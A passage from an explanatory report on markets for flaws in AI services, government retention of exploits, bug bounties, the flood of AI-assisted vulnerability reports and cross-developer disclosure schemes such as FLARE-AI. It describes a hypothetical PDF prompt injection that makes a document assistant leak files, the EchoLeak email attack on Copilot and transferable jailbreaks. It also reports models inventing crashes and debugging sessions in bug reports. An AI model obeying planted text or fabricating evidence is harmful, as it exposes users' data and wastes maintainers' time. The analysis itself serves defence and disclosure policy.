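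There is little evidence that people sell flaws in AI services. The clearest sign of demand is in the Treasury's announcement, which accuses Zelenyuk and Operation Zero of trying to develop ways to extract personal and other sensitive data that users have uploaded to AI applications such as large language models. This is evidence that a broker wanted such data, but not that it found a method, bought a flaw or had a customer.

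BI.ZONE found a seller advertising something close to a flaw in a hosted AI service: a tool for taking over Google accounts after the victim clicked one link. The seller claimed that the tool gave access to the services connected to the account, which would presumably have included the user's conversations with Gemini. Nobody has published confirmation that the tool worked.

Hackers have also claimed to hold data from OmniGPT, a service that gives users access to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other models. According to Cyble, they said they had all users' messages to the chatbot, links to uploaded files and 30,000 email addresses. The alleged theft was from an intermediary, so it is not evidence of a flaw in ChatGPT or Claude, but it could still have exposed the conversations of people who used those models through OmniGPT.

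Attackers have better-documented uses for stolen access. Anthropic (2026) describes a hacktivist who used stolen API keys, the secret codes that let programs use a paid service, in a campaign against several victims. The thief gets the model at someone else's expense, and the developer may investigate the account's owner first. None of this shows how many keys criminals buy or at what price.

0DIN buys jailbreaks lawfully, and Anthropic searches black markets, which suggests it thinks criminals may trade in jailbreaks too. But there is no reliable public price for a universal jailbreak sold to criminals. A buyer would also have trouble keeping one exclusive, since it may be only a few paragraphs of text that the seller can send to someone else.

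Sales of flaws in AI services could be common but hidden, because sellers use private channels and developers don't always publish flaws they have fixed on their own machines. Sales could also be rare, because someone who wants one person's chats may find it cheaper to trick that person into revealing a password, and a government with legal authority over OpenAI can demand the data with a court order. The most likely buyers are therefore criminals who want many accounts and governments that can't get a court order.

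The lawful route is also narrower than it is for phones. A researcher can develop an iPhone exploit on their own phone and sell it to a contractor, but they would have to test a ChatGPT exploit on OpenAI's machines. Anthropic's safe harbour covers only people whose sole purpose is to find and report vulnerabilities, so it doesn't protect someone who tests Claude in order to sell a flaw.

### Whether a government should keep a flaw

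Governments both buy flaws and find their own, and must decide whether to tell the developer. The United States makes this decision through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), in which "equities" means the competing interests of different agencies. The White House published the rules in November 2017.

An agency that learns of a flaw not yet publicly known submits it to a secretariat at the National Security Agency. The secretariat notifies the other agencies in the process, including the Departments of Commerce and Homeland Security and the intelligence services. They consider how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how much damage it could do. They weigh these risks against the intelligence or evidence the flaw could provide and the effect disclosure would have on companies and allies. If the agencies can't agree, a review board votes.

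The rules favour disclosure unless there is an overriding reason to keep the flaw secret, and the board reconsiders undisclosed flaws every year. But an agreement with a seller or a foreign partner can prevent disclosure. The FBI reportedly paid at least $1.3 million for a way into an iPhone in 2016. It said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had bought the use of the tool without learning how it worked. A government that buys tools this way can avoid deciding whether to disclose the flaws they exploit.

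One argument for keeping some flaws secret is that police with a warrant may have no other way to read an encrypted phone, and targeted hacking is less dangerous to the public than requiring every manufacturer to weaken its encryption. Other governments would probably keep their own flaws secret whatever the United States did. Ablon and Bogart also found a low rediscovery rate for private exploits, which suggests that attackers may not find a particular flaw soon.

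The case against governments keeping flaws secret is that everyone else stays exposed, and governments can lose control of what they keep. Google first saw parts of the Coruna exploit kit in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance company was using them. By July a suspected Russian espionage group was using the same kit on compromised Ukrainian websites, and by December a criminal group in China had it. Nobody has publicly established how these groups got it.

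Coruna may have begun as an American government tool. Rocky Cole of the security company iVerify said Coruna's code resembled modules that others had attributed to the US government. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report in which two former L3Harris employees said Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna. Williams ran Trenchant, but the Justice Department hasn't said which exploits he sold, so there is no established link between his thefts and Coruna.

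Less than a month after the discovery of Coruna, researchers announced a second kit, DarkSword. The Hacker News' *DarkSword iOS Exploit Kit Uses 6 Flaws, 3 Zero-Days* (2026) reports that several surveillance companies and suspected state groups had used it against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. Google's researchers see the two kits as evidence of a continuing risk that exploits will spread between attackers.

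These cases weaken the argument from rediscovery. Williams didn't need to find anything, because he already had access to finished tools. An agency should add the chance of theft to the chance of rediscovery, and theft may become more likely as more employees, contractors and foreign partners handle the exploit.

The VEP also has no authority over commercial surveillance companies, which can keep a flaw secret for as long as it sells. Google counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025. Of those it could firmly attribute, surveillance companies or their customers were the first to use 15, states 12 and criminals seeking money nine, according to Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* (2026).

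The United States has a weak case for keeping a flaw secret if it is in a hosted AI service run by an American company. The developer can protect every user at once, so disclosure doesn't expose customers who are slow to update. American agencies can also get many of the service's records through the courts. They can't do that with a service based in China, so they have a stronger intelligence interest in its flaws, but keeping one secret would also leave the service's American users exposed.

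### Whether a bounty can outbid other buyers

At first sight, developers seem to have no hope of ending the trade in flaws by outbidding everyone else, as some people argue they could. Crowdfense advertised up to 12 times as much for a Chrome zero-day as Google paid XBOW, and a government pursuing a particular target may hardly care about the price.

But a bounty doesn't have to match a broker's advertised maximum. The finder may fail to sell the exploit, or may lose later payments if the developer fixes the flaw. Suppose a broker offers $3 million, half at once and half after a year if the exploit still works. If the finder has a 10% chance of selling and the exploit has a 50% chance of surviving the year, the offer is worth $225,000 on average. Google's certain $250,000 is better, even before the finder considers the legal and moral problems with selling. If the chance of a sale is 20%,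 however, the broker's offer is worth $450,000. These probabilities are invented, and a well-known exploit developer could have much better odds.

Finders can't be sure that developers will pay either. XBOW had to replace one flaw in a version of its chain after learning that Google already knew about it. A bounty is most attractive when the developer decides quickly and tells finders in advance how it treats duplicate reports.

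A developer has a better chance of outbidding criminals for a flaw in a hosted service. A criminal has to offer less for a ChatGPT flaw because OpenAI might fix it the next day, while a finder who reports the flaw to OpenAI can be paid even after it is fixed. OpenAI's top reward before bonuses, $100,000, is within the price range that BI.ZONE reports for zero-days on the criminal market, but those prices are for different products, so the comparison doesn't show that OpenAI pays enough.

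Higher rewards also go to people who would have reported anyway. Suppose a developer receives 100 valid reports a year and loses another five flaws to rival buyers. If it raised every reward from $10,000 to $100,000 and won back all five, it would spend an extra $9.5 million, or $1.9 million for each flaw won back. If only those five and 10 of the original 100 reports qualified for the higher reward, the increase would cost $1.4 million, or $280,000 for each flaw won back. The developer therefore has good reason to reserve its largest rewards for the flaws that rival buyers want most.

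A finder might also be paid twice, by selling an exploit to a criminal and reporting the flaw to the developer for a bounty a week later. A broker can discourage this by spreading its payments over time, since a report to the developer would end them. A criminal who pays everything at once has no such protection. The developer might notice the earlier attacks in its logs, but may be unable to connect them to whoever reported the flaw.

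Rival buyers could respond to higher bounties by raising their own prices. Criminals can't do that indefinitely, because they need to profit from the accounts they break into. A government may value an exploit for reasons other than profit, and can keep bidding after a company has stopped. Bounties are therefore much more likely to keep flaws from criminals than from a determined intelligence agency.

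The developer can also compete by making the flaw less valuable to the buyer. In the earlier example, $2 million of the 30-day exploit's $2.3 million value came from data the buyer could copy on the first day. If download limits cut that amount to $200,000 and better monitoring cut the exploit's life to 10 days, the exploit would be worth $300,000. A large developer could afford to match that with a bounty.

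## When AI makes flaws cheap to find

A bounty pays mostly for the effort of searching, and AI tools have greatly reduced that effort. In May 2026 the maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program used by billions of devices, received 18 security reports in 24 hours. Two years earlier, that many reports would have taken two months to arrive, according to the 18 May 2026 newsletter of Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer. He gets these reports from strangers, much as OpenAI and Google do.

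### What AI changes at each step

Someone who would once have spent weeks reading code can now ask a model to read it. AISLE (2026), a company that sells such a tool, says it found an authentication flaw in curl that was 25 years old. Anyone can run an AI tool on curl because its code is public. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) explains that HackerOne has seen especially high submission rates in programmes that cover open-source code, partly because several people run the same tools on the same files. The code behind a service like ChatGPT is mostly private, so an outsider's AI agent has to probe the running service.

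AI also makes a flaw easier to prove. Many reports now come with a *reproducer*, a small program or input that triggers the fault. But a model can also invent the proof. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines a report that described a faulty function, a crash and a debugging session, all of which were made up.

With AI, writing a report takes almost no effort. According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the average report is three times as long as it used to be, and there are 15 times as many duplicates as in 2023. A maintainer of Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, triages 20 to 40 reports a week, almost all of them written by AI, according to Adventures in Nodeland's *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026).

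Triage has not sped up as much. Stenberg says that each report takes hours or days to assess and that the better ones take longer. In his experience, models are good at finding bugs but often wrong about whether an attacker could exploit them. Someone who knows how people use the software still has to judge that.

Fixing a confirmed flaw in curl is usually quick, though the reports rarely include a fix. AI can write one, but someone has to check it. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026) describes a test by researchers at 1Password, a maker of password managers, in which 49.3% of AI-written patches left the flaw exploitable in at least one way. Only about 26% fixed the flaw without side effects. The models did much better when the researchers gave them background on the software, which a developer's own engineers can supply more easily than an outsider.

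### Too many false reports, or too many true ones

A developer can run out of staff time because false reports look plausible and have to be checked, or because true reports arrive faster than its engineers can fix the flaws. Suppose a developer receives 1,000 reports, each takes an hour to check, and 50 are valid. Its staff spend 1,000 hours checking, or 20 hours for each real flaw. If each fix takes another 10 hours, checking and fixing take 1,500 hours in total.

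The table shows what happens if false reports double, or if valid ones do. The last column assumes that the staff have only 1,500 hours, take reports in random order and fix each real flaw as they reach it. All these figures are invented.

| | Reports | Valid | Checking hours per valid report | Hours to check and fix everything | Flaws fixed in 1,500 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 1,500 | 50 |
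| False reports double | 1,950 | 50 | 39 | 2,450 | 31 |
| Valid reports double | 1,050 | 100 | 10.5 | 2,050 | 73 |

When false reports double, users are worse off because 19 flaws that the developer would have fixed are still waiting in the queue. When valid reports double, each one costs about half as much to find and the developer fixes more flaws. But 27 flaws remain open, and at least one outsider knows about each of them. A filter would help with the false reports but do little about the valid ones. To handle those, the developer needs more engineers or faster ways to repair and test code.

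Duplicate reports waste staff time just as false ones do, even when they are accurate, because staff learn nothing new from them. But they are also a sign that attackers may be using the same tool.

The curl project has had both problems. During 2025 and early 2026, it mostly suffered from false reports. By April 2026, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), junk was no longer a problem, but reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. About 15% to 16% of them were confirmed as vulnerabilities, a slightly higher share than before AI tools, and many of the rest described real bugs that were not security flaws. Some people have urged Stenberg to ignore anything an AI helped to write. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he answers that the reports are usually accurate, though much too wordy, and that ignoring them would leave curl's users vulnerable.

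Figures that HackerOne published in spring 2026 also suggest that developers lack the capacity to keep up with repairs. Submissions had grown by 76% in a year, while the share confirmed as exploitable held steady at about 25%, so the number of confirmed flaws must have grown by about as much. Remediation improved by only 19%. If developers had been fixing 100 flaws for every 100 confirmed a year earlier, they would now be fixing 119 of every 176. HackerOne sells help with this problem, but its claim that backlogs reached a record is consistent with these figures.

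Companies with enough money can fix many more flaws than before. Microsoft fixed 79 in its monthly update of March 2026 and 966 in September's, TechRadar reports. Oracle fixed a record 1,449 in July, according to Carrier Management (2026). A project with a small core team, such as curl, can't increase its repairs that much.

### How curl, Google and the platforms responded

The curl project ran a bug bounty from April 2019 until the end of January 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg called the closure an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". The project also left HackerOne, but returned in March because GitHub's reporting system was not good enough.

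The payments may not have caused the junk, even though both stopped at about the same time. More capable models, including Claude Opus 4.6, also came out in February, and several bounty platforms date the surge in AI-assisted reports to that month (Ng, 2026, *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*). People who had been sending curl invented flaws may have started using tools that found real ones. The experience of curl does show that volunteers and companies will keep sending reports without a bounty, now that a report takes so little effort.

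By late May, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026). In July the project stopped taking vulnerability reports for a while to give its security team a rest. By late October, about 10 reports were arriving every day. The team then decided to handle low- and medium-severity flaws in public from 26 October and keep only high and critical ones private until a fix was ready, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 24 October 2026. This saves work, and it gives up little secrecy if other people's tools are finding the same minor flaws. Handling flaws in public would be riskier for a chat service, where even a minor flaw may need no further work to exploit.

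In March 2026 Google's open-source bounty began to require stronger proof for some projects, such as a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service, or a fix that the project had already accepted. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) presents this as a ban on AI-generated submissions, but the Google statement it quotes is about proof. On 1 October Google went further and stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source software because of a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Markovic's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026) reports that Google may still accept reports of some of these flaws through its cloud bounty and has promised an update in early 2027. Google also directs finders to a programme that pays for security improvements to its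 open-source projects.

Google has also changed its rewards for Android and Chrome flaws. It raised the top Android reward, for gaining lasting control of a Pixel phone's security chip without any action by the user, from $1 million to $1.5 million. SecurityWeek reports that Google cut the standard rewards for Chrome flaws because its own tools can now explain bugs and suggest fixes. It now prefers short reports that contain little more than a way to reproduce the bug. Google still expected its total payments for 2026 to exceed the previous year's record of $17.1 million, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (2026). These changes fit the evidence from Google's 2024 increase, when higher rewards had their clearest effect on the hardest targets. OpenAI raised its rewards for medium flaws as well as critical ones in November, so it may attract more of the reports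 that Google now wants to pay less for.

Other programmes have closed or narrowed. The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for flaws in shared open-source software, paused submissions because of AI-generated reports. GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Intel suspended a bounty that paid up to $100,000 per flaw, but it has not confirmed that AI reports were the reason (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program*).

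HackerOne received 130% more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. It now checks finders' identities before they can submit to a paid programme, and lets customers limit how many reports their public programmes receive. Its AI agents process nearly half of all reports, closing clear cases such as spam and duplicates. Lee says the agents match or beat human analysts on these simpler decisions. Lee also says that 92% of new critical reports in October got a validation decision within 24 hours. HackenProof, a platform for cryptocurrency companies, says AI triages 70% of its submissions without human help.

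### Which honest newcomers each filter excludes

A proof requirement would not stop Mira, who can list the exact steps and show the result from her two test accounts, but it would stop someone like Uzonyi, who could not make ChatGPT repeat the apparent leak he had reported. It also filters out less than it used to, since AI can write a convincing reproducer. The best version requires a test that the developer can run automatically, so that reports of made-up crashes fail without anyone having to check them by hand.

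Reputation filters are harshest on newcomers. In January 2026, after receiving more than 30 reports in a month, the Node.js project began requiring a minimum score on HackerOne, based on the quality of a person's past reports. It promised that people without a score could still submit a few. On 19 February it withdrew that exception, and Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) tells newcomers to contact its security staff through a chat workspace instead. Mira has never reported anything, so she would have to find that workspace and persuade someone there to read her message. The rule also excludes people who could become very good at finding flaws. Google's higher rewards attracted a small group of unusually productive newcomers, none of whom would have had a record with Google.

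Deposits make finders pay for wasting the developer's time. Since October the team behind Firedancer, software for the Solana cryptocurrency network, has required finders to destroy one unit of the currency for each report they want considered for a bounty. They lose it even if the report is a duplicate. A deposit deters finders who only want money if the deposit is larger than their average reward, which is the bounty multiplied by the chance of winning it. A careless finder with a 1% chance of a $5,000 bounty would get $50 on average, so a $100 deposit would deter them. With a 5% chance the average reward is $250, and the finder will keep submitting.

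Mira has an 80% chance of receiving $5,000, so she would come out well ahead on average, but a student may not have $100 to risk. She also can't know whether somebody else has already reported the flaw. A developer could refund the deposit for any report made in good faith, including duplicates, and should never ask for a deposit from people who don't want a reward.

A limit on each person's open reports would hardly affect Mira, who has only one. The curl project limits each contributor to two proposed code changes at a time. A similar limit on vulnerability reports would hold back the most productive finders, such as AISLE, which sent curl 29 findings in August, 28 of them valid. A developer can raise the limit for finders who have proved reliable. People can get round the limit by opening more accounts. Identity checks make this harder, but they exclude finders who have good reasons to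 stay anonymous. HackerOne leaves its unpaid disclosure programmes open to people who have not verified their identity.

A limit on the total number of reports a programme accepts is much worse than a limit per person. Once the total is reached, the programme may turn away someone who has found a way into every user's mailbox. A developer that sets a total limit needs a separate route for urgent reports.

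Automatic triage excludes nobody in advance, but its mistakes can be hard to see. Kakavas's *Agents vs. agents* describes an AI agent at the software company Elastic that assesses a report for $2 and matches human decisions 85% of the time. In a programme where 5% of reports are valid, a system that rejected everything would agree with a perfect human reviewer 95% of the time, so the agreement rate is a poor measure of how many real flaws the agent misses. An agent that closed 500 of the 1,000 reports in the earlier example and was wrong about only 1% of those would still reject five valid reports, a tenth of all the valid ones. HackerOne sends a closed report back to a person if the finder comments on it, but a newcomer may assume that the decision is final.

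For a service like ChatGPT, a limit on reports per person combined with an automatic test would probably keep out the most junk while hindering people like Mira the least. The developer would still need staff to investigate reports like Uzonyi's.

### Google's count of flaws and attacks

In October 2026 Google's threat-intelligence group published a study of vulnerabilities disclosed and exploited from January 2025 to August 2026. According to Help Net Security's summary, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), new entries in the CVE list rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026.

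That percentage is a little misleading because attackers had had only days or weeks to use the flaws disclosed in August, and nobody sees every attack. The number of exploited vulnerabilities also rose quickly, from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026. The monthly rate increased by 67%, from about 10.6 to 17.6, so the new entries are not all harmless.

The study also compared flaws that AI had probably found with the rest.

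| | Probably found by AI | Found by other means |
|---|---|---|
| Let an attacker run code remotely | 50% | 26% |
| Rated low risk | 39% | 69% |
| Rated medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| Remainder, rated higher | 3% | 3% |

The last row is 100% minus the low and medium shares. AI tools found far fewer trivial flaws, but the share of flaws in the top ratings was about the same. Google's researchers think much of the difference arises because research teams tend to use the tools on infrastructure and on code that controls privileges. The CVE list also has no standard label for flaws that AI found, so Google had to guess which ones belonged in the first column.

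Attackers can use these findings quickly. Hacktron, the company that later got into OpenAI through its forum, used its AI agent to find a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups were doing so within seven.

Google counted 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related software over the 20 months, more than 1,500 of them disclosed in 2026. Half of the 2026 total affected frameworks for building agents, which link a model to tools and data. Another 212 were in programs that run models or pass requests to them. Attackers are confirmed to have exploited only a handful of these flaws. One was in LiteLLM, a gateway that companies use to send requests to several developers' models, and it let an attacker take over the machine and steal the keys. A company's prompts could leak through such a gateway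 even if ChatGPT had no flaw.

Most programs in this count are ones that customers install. Google warns that providers of hosted services often fix AI-found flaws without requesting a CVE number, so the true total is higher.

Google's new disclosure rule will fill part of that gap for its own services. Google will automatically publish reports submitted to its main bounty on or after 1 December 2026 if they earned at least $10,000. It will do so once 30 days have passed since the fix and seven since the finder learned of the reward. Reports about unreleased products submitted through special events are exempt. The threshold will leave out many serious flaws. For example, OpenAI paid Parameter $5,000 for the flaw in ChatGPT's shared links, and a report that earned the same amount from Google would not be covered by the rule.

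### Will cheap discovery drain the stock of flaws?

Optimists expect AI to leave few flaws undiscovered. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 271 defects after using Anthropic's Mythos model, and wrote that the defects are finite and that "we are entering a world where we can finally find them all". A reader who works on HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic, commented similarly under Stenberg's April post that the project's developers were clearing a backlog of bugs, some more than 10 years old, and expected fewer reports and emergency releases afterwards. If this is right, keeping a flaw secret will become pointless, because someone else will soon find and report it. The low rediscovery rates of 2017 would no longer apply, and an exploit might be useless two months after a broker bought it.

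Pessimists expect attackers to gain because flaws have become easy to find but not to fix. Stenberg thinks this is probably a good time for attackers, who can run the same tools before overworked projects have fixed the flaws those tools find. Getting everyone to install the fixed versions takes longer still. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first case of an attacker having a zero-day exploit that the company believes AI helped develop. Google found the exploit before the planned mass attack and may have prevented it.

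Both predictions could be right at different times. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects code to become harder to exploit than ever, but only after a "critical window of risk". The length of that window depends as much on fixing flaws as on finding them. Suppose a program contains 500 flaws and its developers add five more every month. If they find and fix 10% of the flaws each month, the number will settle at 50 (5 ÷ 0.10). If they fix only 1%, it will stay at 500 no matter how many flaws the tools find.

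The evidence from curl is mixed on whether flaws are running out. In August, after other AI systems had found nothing more, AISLE found 28 valid problems, six of which received CVE numbers in the next release. The October release fixed 24 vulnerabilities. Ten days later the project had confirmed 13 more, and on 5 November an Anthropic scanner reported another 45 findings (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). So flaws remained even in code that many people had searched. But the scanner rated 44 of its 45 findings low severity and the other medium. The serious flaws may be running out first, which matters more to users than the total number.

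Running the same tool on the same program every few months, at the same cost, would be a better test of whether serious flaws are running out than counting new reports, because the tools keep improving. If the tool finds fewer serious flaws each time, developers are reducing the number it can find. The age of the flaws would also help. Mostly old flaws suggest a backlog that will eventually end, whereas mostly recent ones suggest that developers are adding flaws as fast as they remove them.

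Researchers could test whether hoarding still works by examining the exploits in leaked or captured attack kits and counting how many of the flaws someone else had already reported. If most had been fixed before the attackers could use them, hoarding would be losing its value. Broker prices would be harder to interpret, since they might fall because exploits stop working sooner or rise because good exploits have become scarce.

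Attack figures so far are closer to what the pessimists expect. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google counted 90 zero-days in 2025, within the range of 60 to 100 a year seen since 2021. In 2026 the average rose to 11 a month, a rate of about 132 a year. Google's researchers attribute most of the overall growth in exploitation to *n-days*, flaws that are already public, and suggest that attackers may be using AI to study patches and turn them into exploits. If the optimists are right, zero-day attacks should start to fall within a few years. If n-day attacks keep rising after that, the main remaining problem will be slow installation of patches.

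A hosted service should do better than installed software on both counts, since its code is private and one fix reaches every user. But its developer still has to update the open-source components on its own machines, and attackers can study those components as easily as the developer can. OpenAI could show whether ChatGPT is getting safer in this way by publishing how many serious flaws it finds each quarter, how long each had been in the code and how long it took to fix.

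## Telling customers, governments and other developers

Fixing a flaw in ChatGPT does not protect people who use another company's model with the same flaw. Customers also cannot tell from the fix whether somebody used the flaw against them beforehand.

### One flaw in three organisations

Suppose Mira discovers that hidden text in a PDF can make a document assistant send passages from other files to a stranger's website. A software firm sells the assistant, which runs on a model rented from a large developer. A national benefits agency in the EU uses the assistant to summarise claimants' letters, so anyone who can write to the agency can attack it.

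Mira reports the flaw to the model's developer, whose engineers retrain the model and cut the attack's success rate from 50% to 5%. But the software firm still uses an older version because a new one might change how its product behaves, so its customers are no safer. If the firm knew about the problem, it could stop the leak completely by preventing the assistant from contacting unknown websites. The agency can't change the software, but only the agency knows whose letters the assistant read, and that one of those people is hiding from a violent former partner.

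| | What it can change | What it can check | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How often the model obeys planted text | Requests to its model | The method and its success rate |
| Software firm | The assistant's permissions and model version | What the assistant fetched and sent | The method and the affected versions |
| Benefits agency | Whether staff use the assistant | Letters received and files exposed | The dates, the feature and the signs of an attack |

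The same PDF may also work on other developers' models, and those developers may never test it unless someone tells them about it. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues developed jailbreak texts on models anyone can download, then found that the texts often worked on commercial models whose inner workings they could not see. The texts succeeded much less often against Claude than against ChatGPT, so a finder can't assume that every developer has the same problem.

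A flaw in one model can also affect many products. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny of the university's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC, says that people who report a problem in one system are not checking all the companies that might share it. Often they have no way to check. The model developer knows which firms pay for access, but not which agencies and hospitals those firms sell to.

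Makers of conventional software have struggled for years to tell customers which products a flaw affects. At a forum in July (CVE Program, 2026), Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat described how inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to connect a flaw in a component with the products that contain it. Customers then get false alarms, or can't tell whether they are affected. She suggested that suppliers include a standard reference to each component's source in the parts lists that accompany their software. For an AI product, such a list would also need to give the model and its version.

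### What Microsoft told customers about Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a workplace assistant that answers questions using a company's email and files. Many customers investigate leaks using an audit log, which records who opened which file. In July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, found that if he asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, the log did not record that Copilot had read the file. An employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential plans this way without leaving a log entry for those files.

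Korman reported the flaw on 4 July, and Microsoft had fixed it by 17 August. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical" and told him it would not assign a CVE number or notify customers. Korman published his own account two days after the fix.

Customers had nothing to install, but some had reason to recheck past investigations. A company that had searched its log and found nothing might have wrongly cleared somebody. It needed to know the dates between which the log was unreliable, and the fix could not restore the missing entries.

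Two months earlier, Microsoft had handled another Copilot flaw differently. Aim Security showed that an email could make Copilot leak a user's data without the user clicking on anything, and named the flaw EchoLeak. Microsoft rated it critical and published a CVE number. It told customers that it had fixed the flaw, that they didn't need to do anything, and that it knew of no victims. Microsoft had promised in 2024 to publish CVE numbers for critical cloud vulnerabilities, but that promise didn't require it to disclose the audit log flaw.

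Whether customers would act differently if they knew about a flaw is a better test than severity of whether they need to be told. The CVE Program's rules similarly recommend assigning a number to a flaw when someone other than the supplier needs to act or assess the risk. The audit log flaw meets this condition because only customers could judge which of their past investigations to reopen.

A notice about a flaw can be short. It should name the affected feature, give the dates the flaw began and ended, describe the data at risk, and say what the developer found in its own logs and how far back those logs go.

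### FLARE-AI

Several AI researchers asked Longpre and colleagues where to report a flaw that affected more than one developer. The answer was usually several places, each with its own form. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling in forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

Longpre and colleagues' alternative, FLARE-AI, produces one report that a finder can send to many recipients. To design it, they compared 12 reporting systems. Google and Anthropic each had one, and OpenAI had two. The others came from CERT/CC, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the non-profit research organisation MITRE, the bounty programme 0DIN, and four groups that collect or classify AI failures.

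Between June and August 2025, the FLARE-AI team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI developers, including Meta and NVIDIA. Some security researchers tried out early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting real flaws they had already found. The team identified five problems and designed a part of FLARE-AI to deal with each.

| Problem | What the survey found | What FLARE-AI does |
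|---|---|---|
| Finding a channel | Many researchers did not know their options, and only 3 of 12 systems took anonymous reports | Lists 15 reporting systems and when to use each |
| Knowing what is in scope | Some systems took only incidents, others only vulnerabilities, and their categories did not match | Accepts every kind of flaw |
| Giving useful details | Forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and most did not ask for the model's version | Requires 6 fields and shows up to 30 if they are relevant |
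| Passing reports on | 8 of 12 had a process for sharing, but there was little sign that developers told competitors | Sends one report to several recipients |
| Handling illegal material | Only one form gave guidance on child sexual abuse material | Refuses such reports and directs people to the proper authorities |

The form begins with yes-or-no questions. One screens out child sexual abuse material, because possessing or submitting the evidence can be illegal. Two more cover whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether somebody with bad intentions could use it. The answers sort reports into vulnerabilities, security incidents, hazards and real-world incidents. Mira's PDF is a vulnerability that becomes a security incident once somebody uses it to attack the benefits agency.

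Finders then name the affected systems, and FLARE-AI shows which policies the flaw may violate. It suggests sending the report to the systems' developers, to CERT/CC for security vulnerabilities, and to incident databases if someone has been harmed. The finder chooses who receives the report, or downloads it and sends it independently. FLARE-AI writes the report in a standard format that recipients' software can read and convert. It is designed to give developers the full technical details but incident databases only what is public. It keeps no central store of reports, because one could attract people looking for unfixed flaws.

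This would save Mira a lot of typing, but it might not help the benefits agency. If she names only the model, FLARE-AI cannot identify which software firms built products on that model. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to address flaws that spread through such supply chains.

Easier distribution also means that bad reports waste more time. If somebody uses AI to invent a flaw and sends the report to 12 developers with one click, and each spends an hour checking it, they lose 12 hours in total. Security researchers warned during the consultation that near-identical reports could flood the system, and suggested software that recognises when two reports mean the same thing. A coordinator would save more time by checking each report once before passing it on, but this would delay urgent reports.

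FLARE-AI is only partly in use. Zhu and colleagues released it on 1 July 2026 as a working demonstration that delivered reports to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. According to Carnegie Mellon University, one connection leads to CERT/CC. No one has published a count of the reports it has carried, and Longpre and colleagues have not yet tested whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. They consulted mainly North American and European organisations, so the form may suit finders elsewhere less well. Filing a report through FLARE-AI does not fulfil a company's legal duty to notify a regulator.

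### What coordinators do with AI flaws

CERT/CC handles cases through an online platform called VINCE, where finders and all the affected companies can discuss a flaw in private. When a report arrives from FLARE-AI, specialists from CERT/CC and the institute's AI Security Incident Response Team review it. If it warrants action, they contact the developers and the firms that build on those developers' models. They can also assign CVE numbers and publish a notice for everyone else. In Mira's case, this is how the software firm is most likely to learn of the flaw.

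CISA also uses VINCE, as its main tool for coordinated disclosure. MITRE collects reports of attacks on AI systems through a project called ATLAS, mainly so that defenders can learn from them. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities and threats with each other. They share it privately, so outsiders can't tell whether a report to one member reaches the rest.

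The US government has added a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, mainly to handle flaws that AI finds in all kinds of software. President Trump ordered it on 2 June 2026, and the White House announced it on 14 July. The Treasury manages it, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* (2026). Gold Eagle checks reports, removes duplicates and opens a case in VINCE for those that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). A White House official said that engineers from government and industry would then decide which flaws to fix first (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*).

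Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything, and the White House would not name the companies taking part. Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said the government's promises were overblown, but the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. That would be useful if it works, because curl and many other projects already receive more valid reports than they can handle.

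### When a hosted AI flaw gets a number

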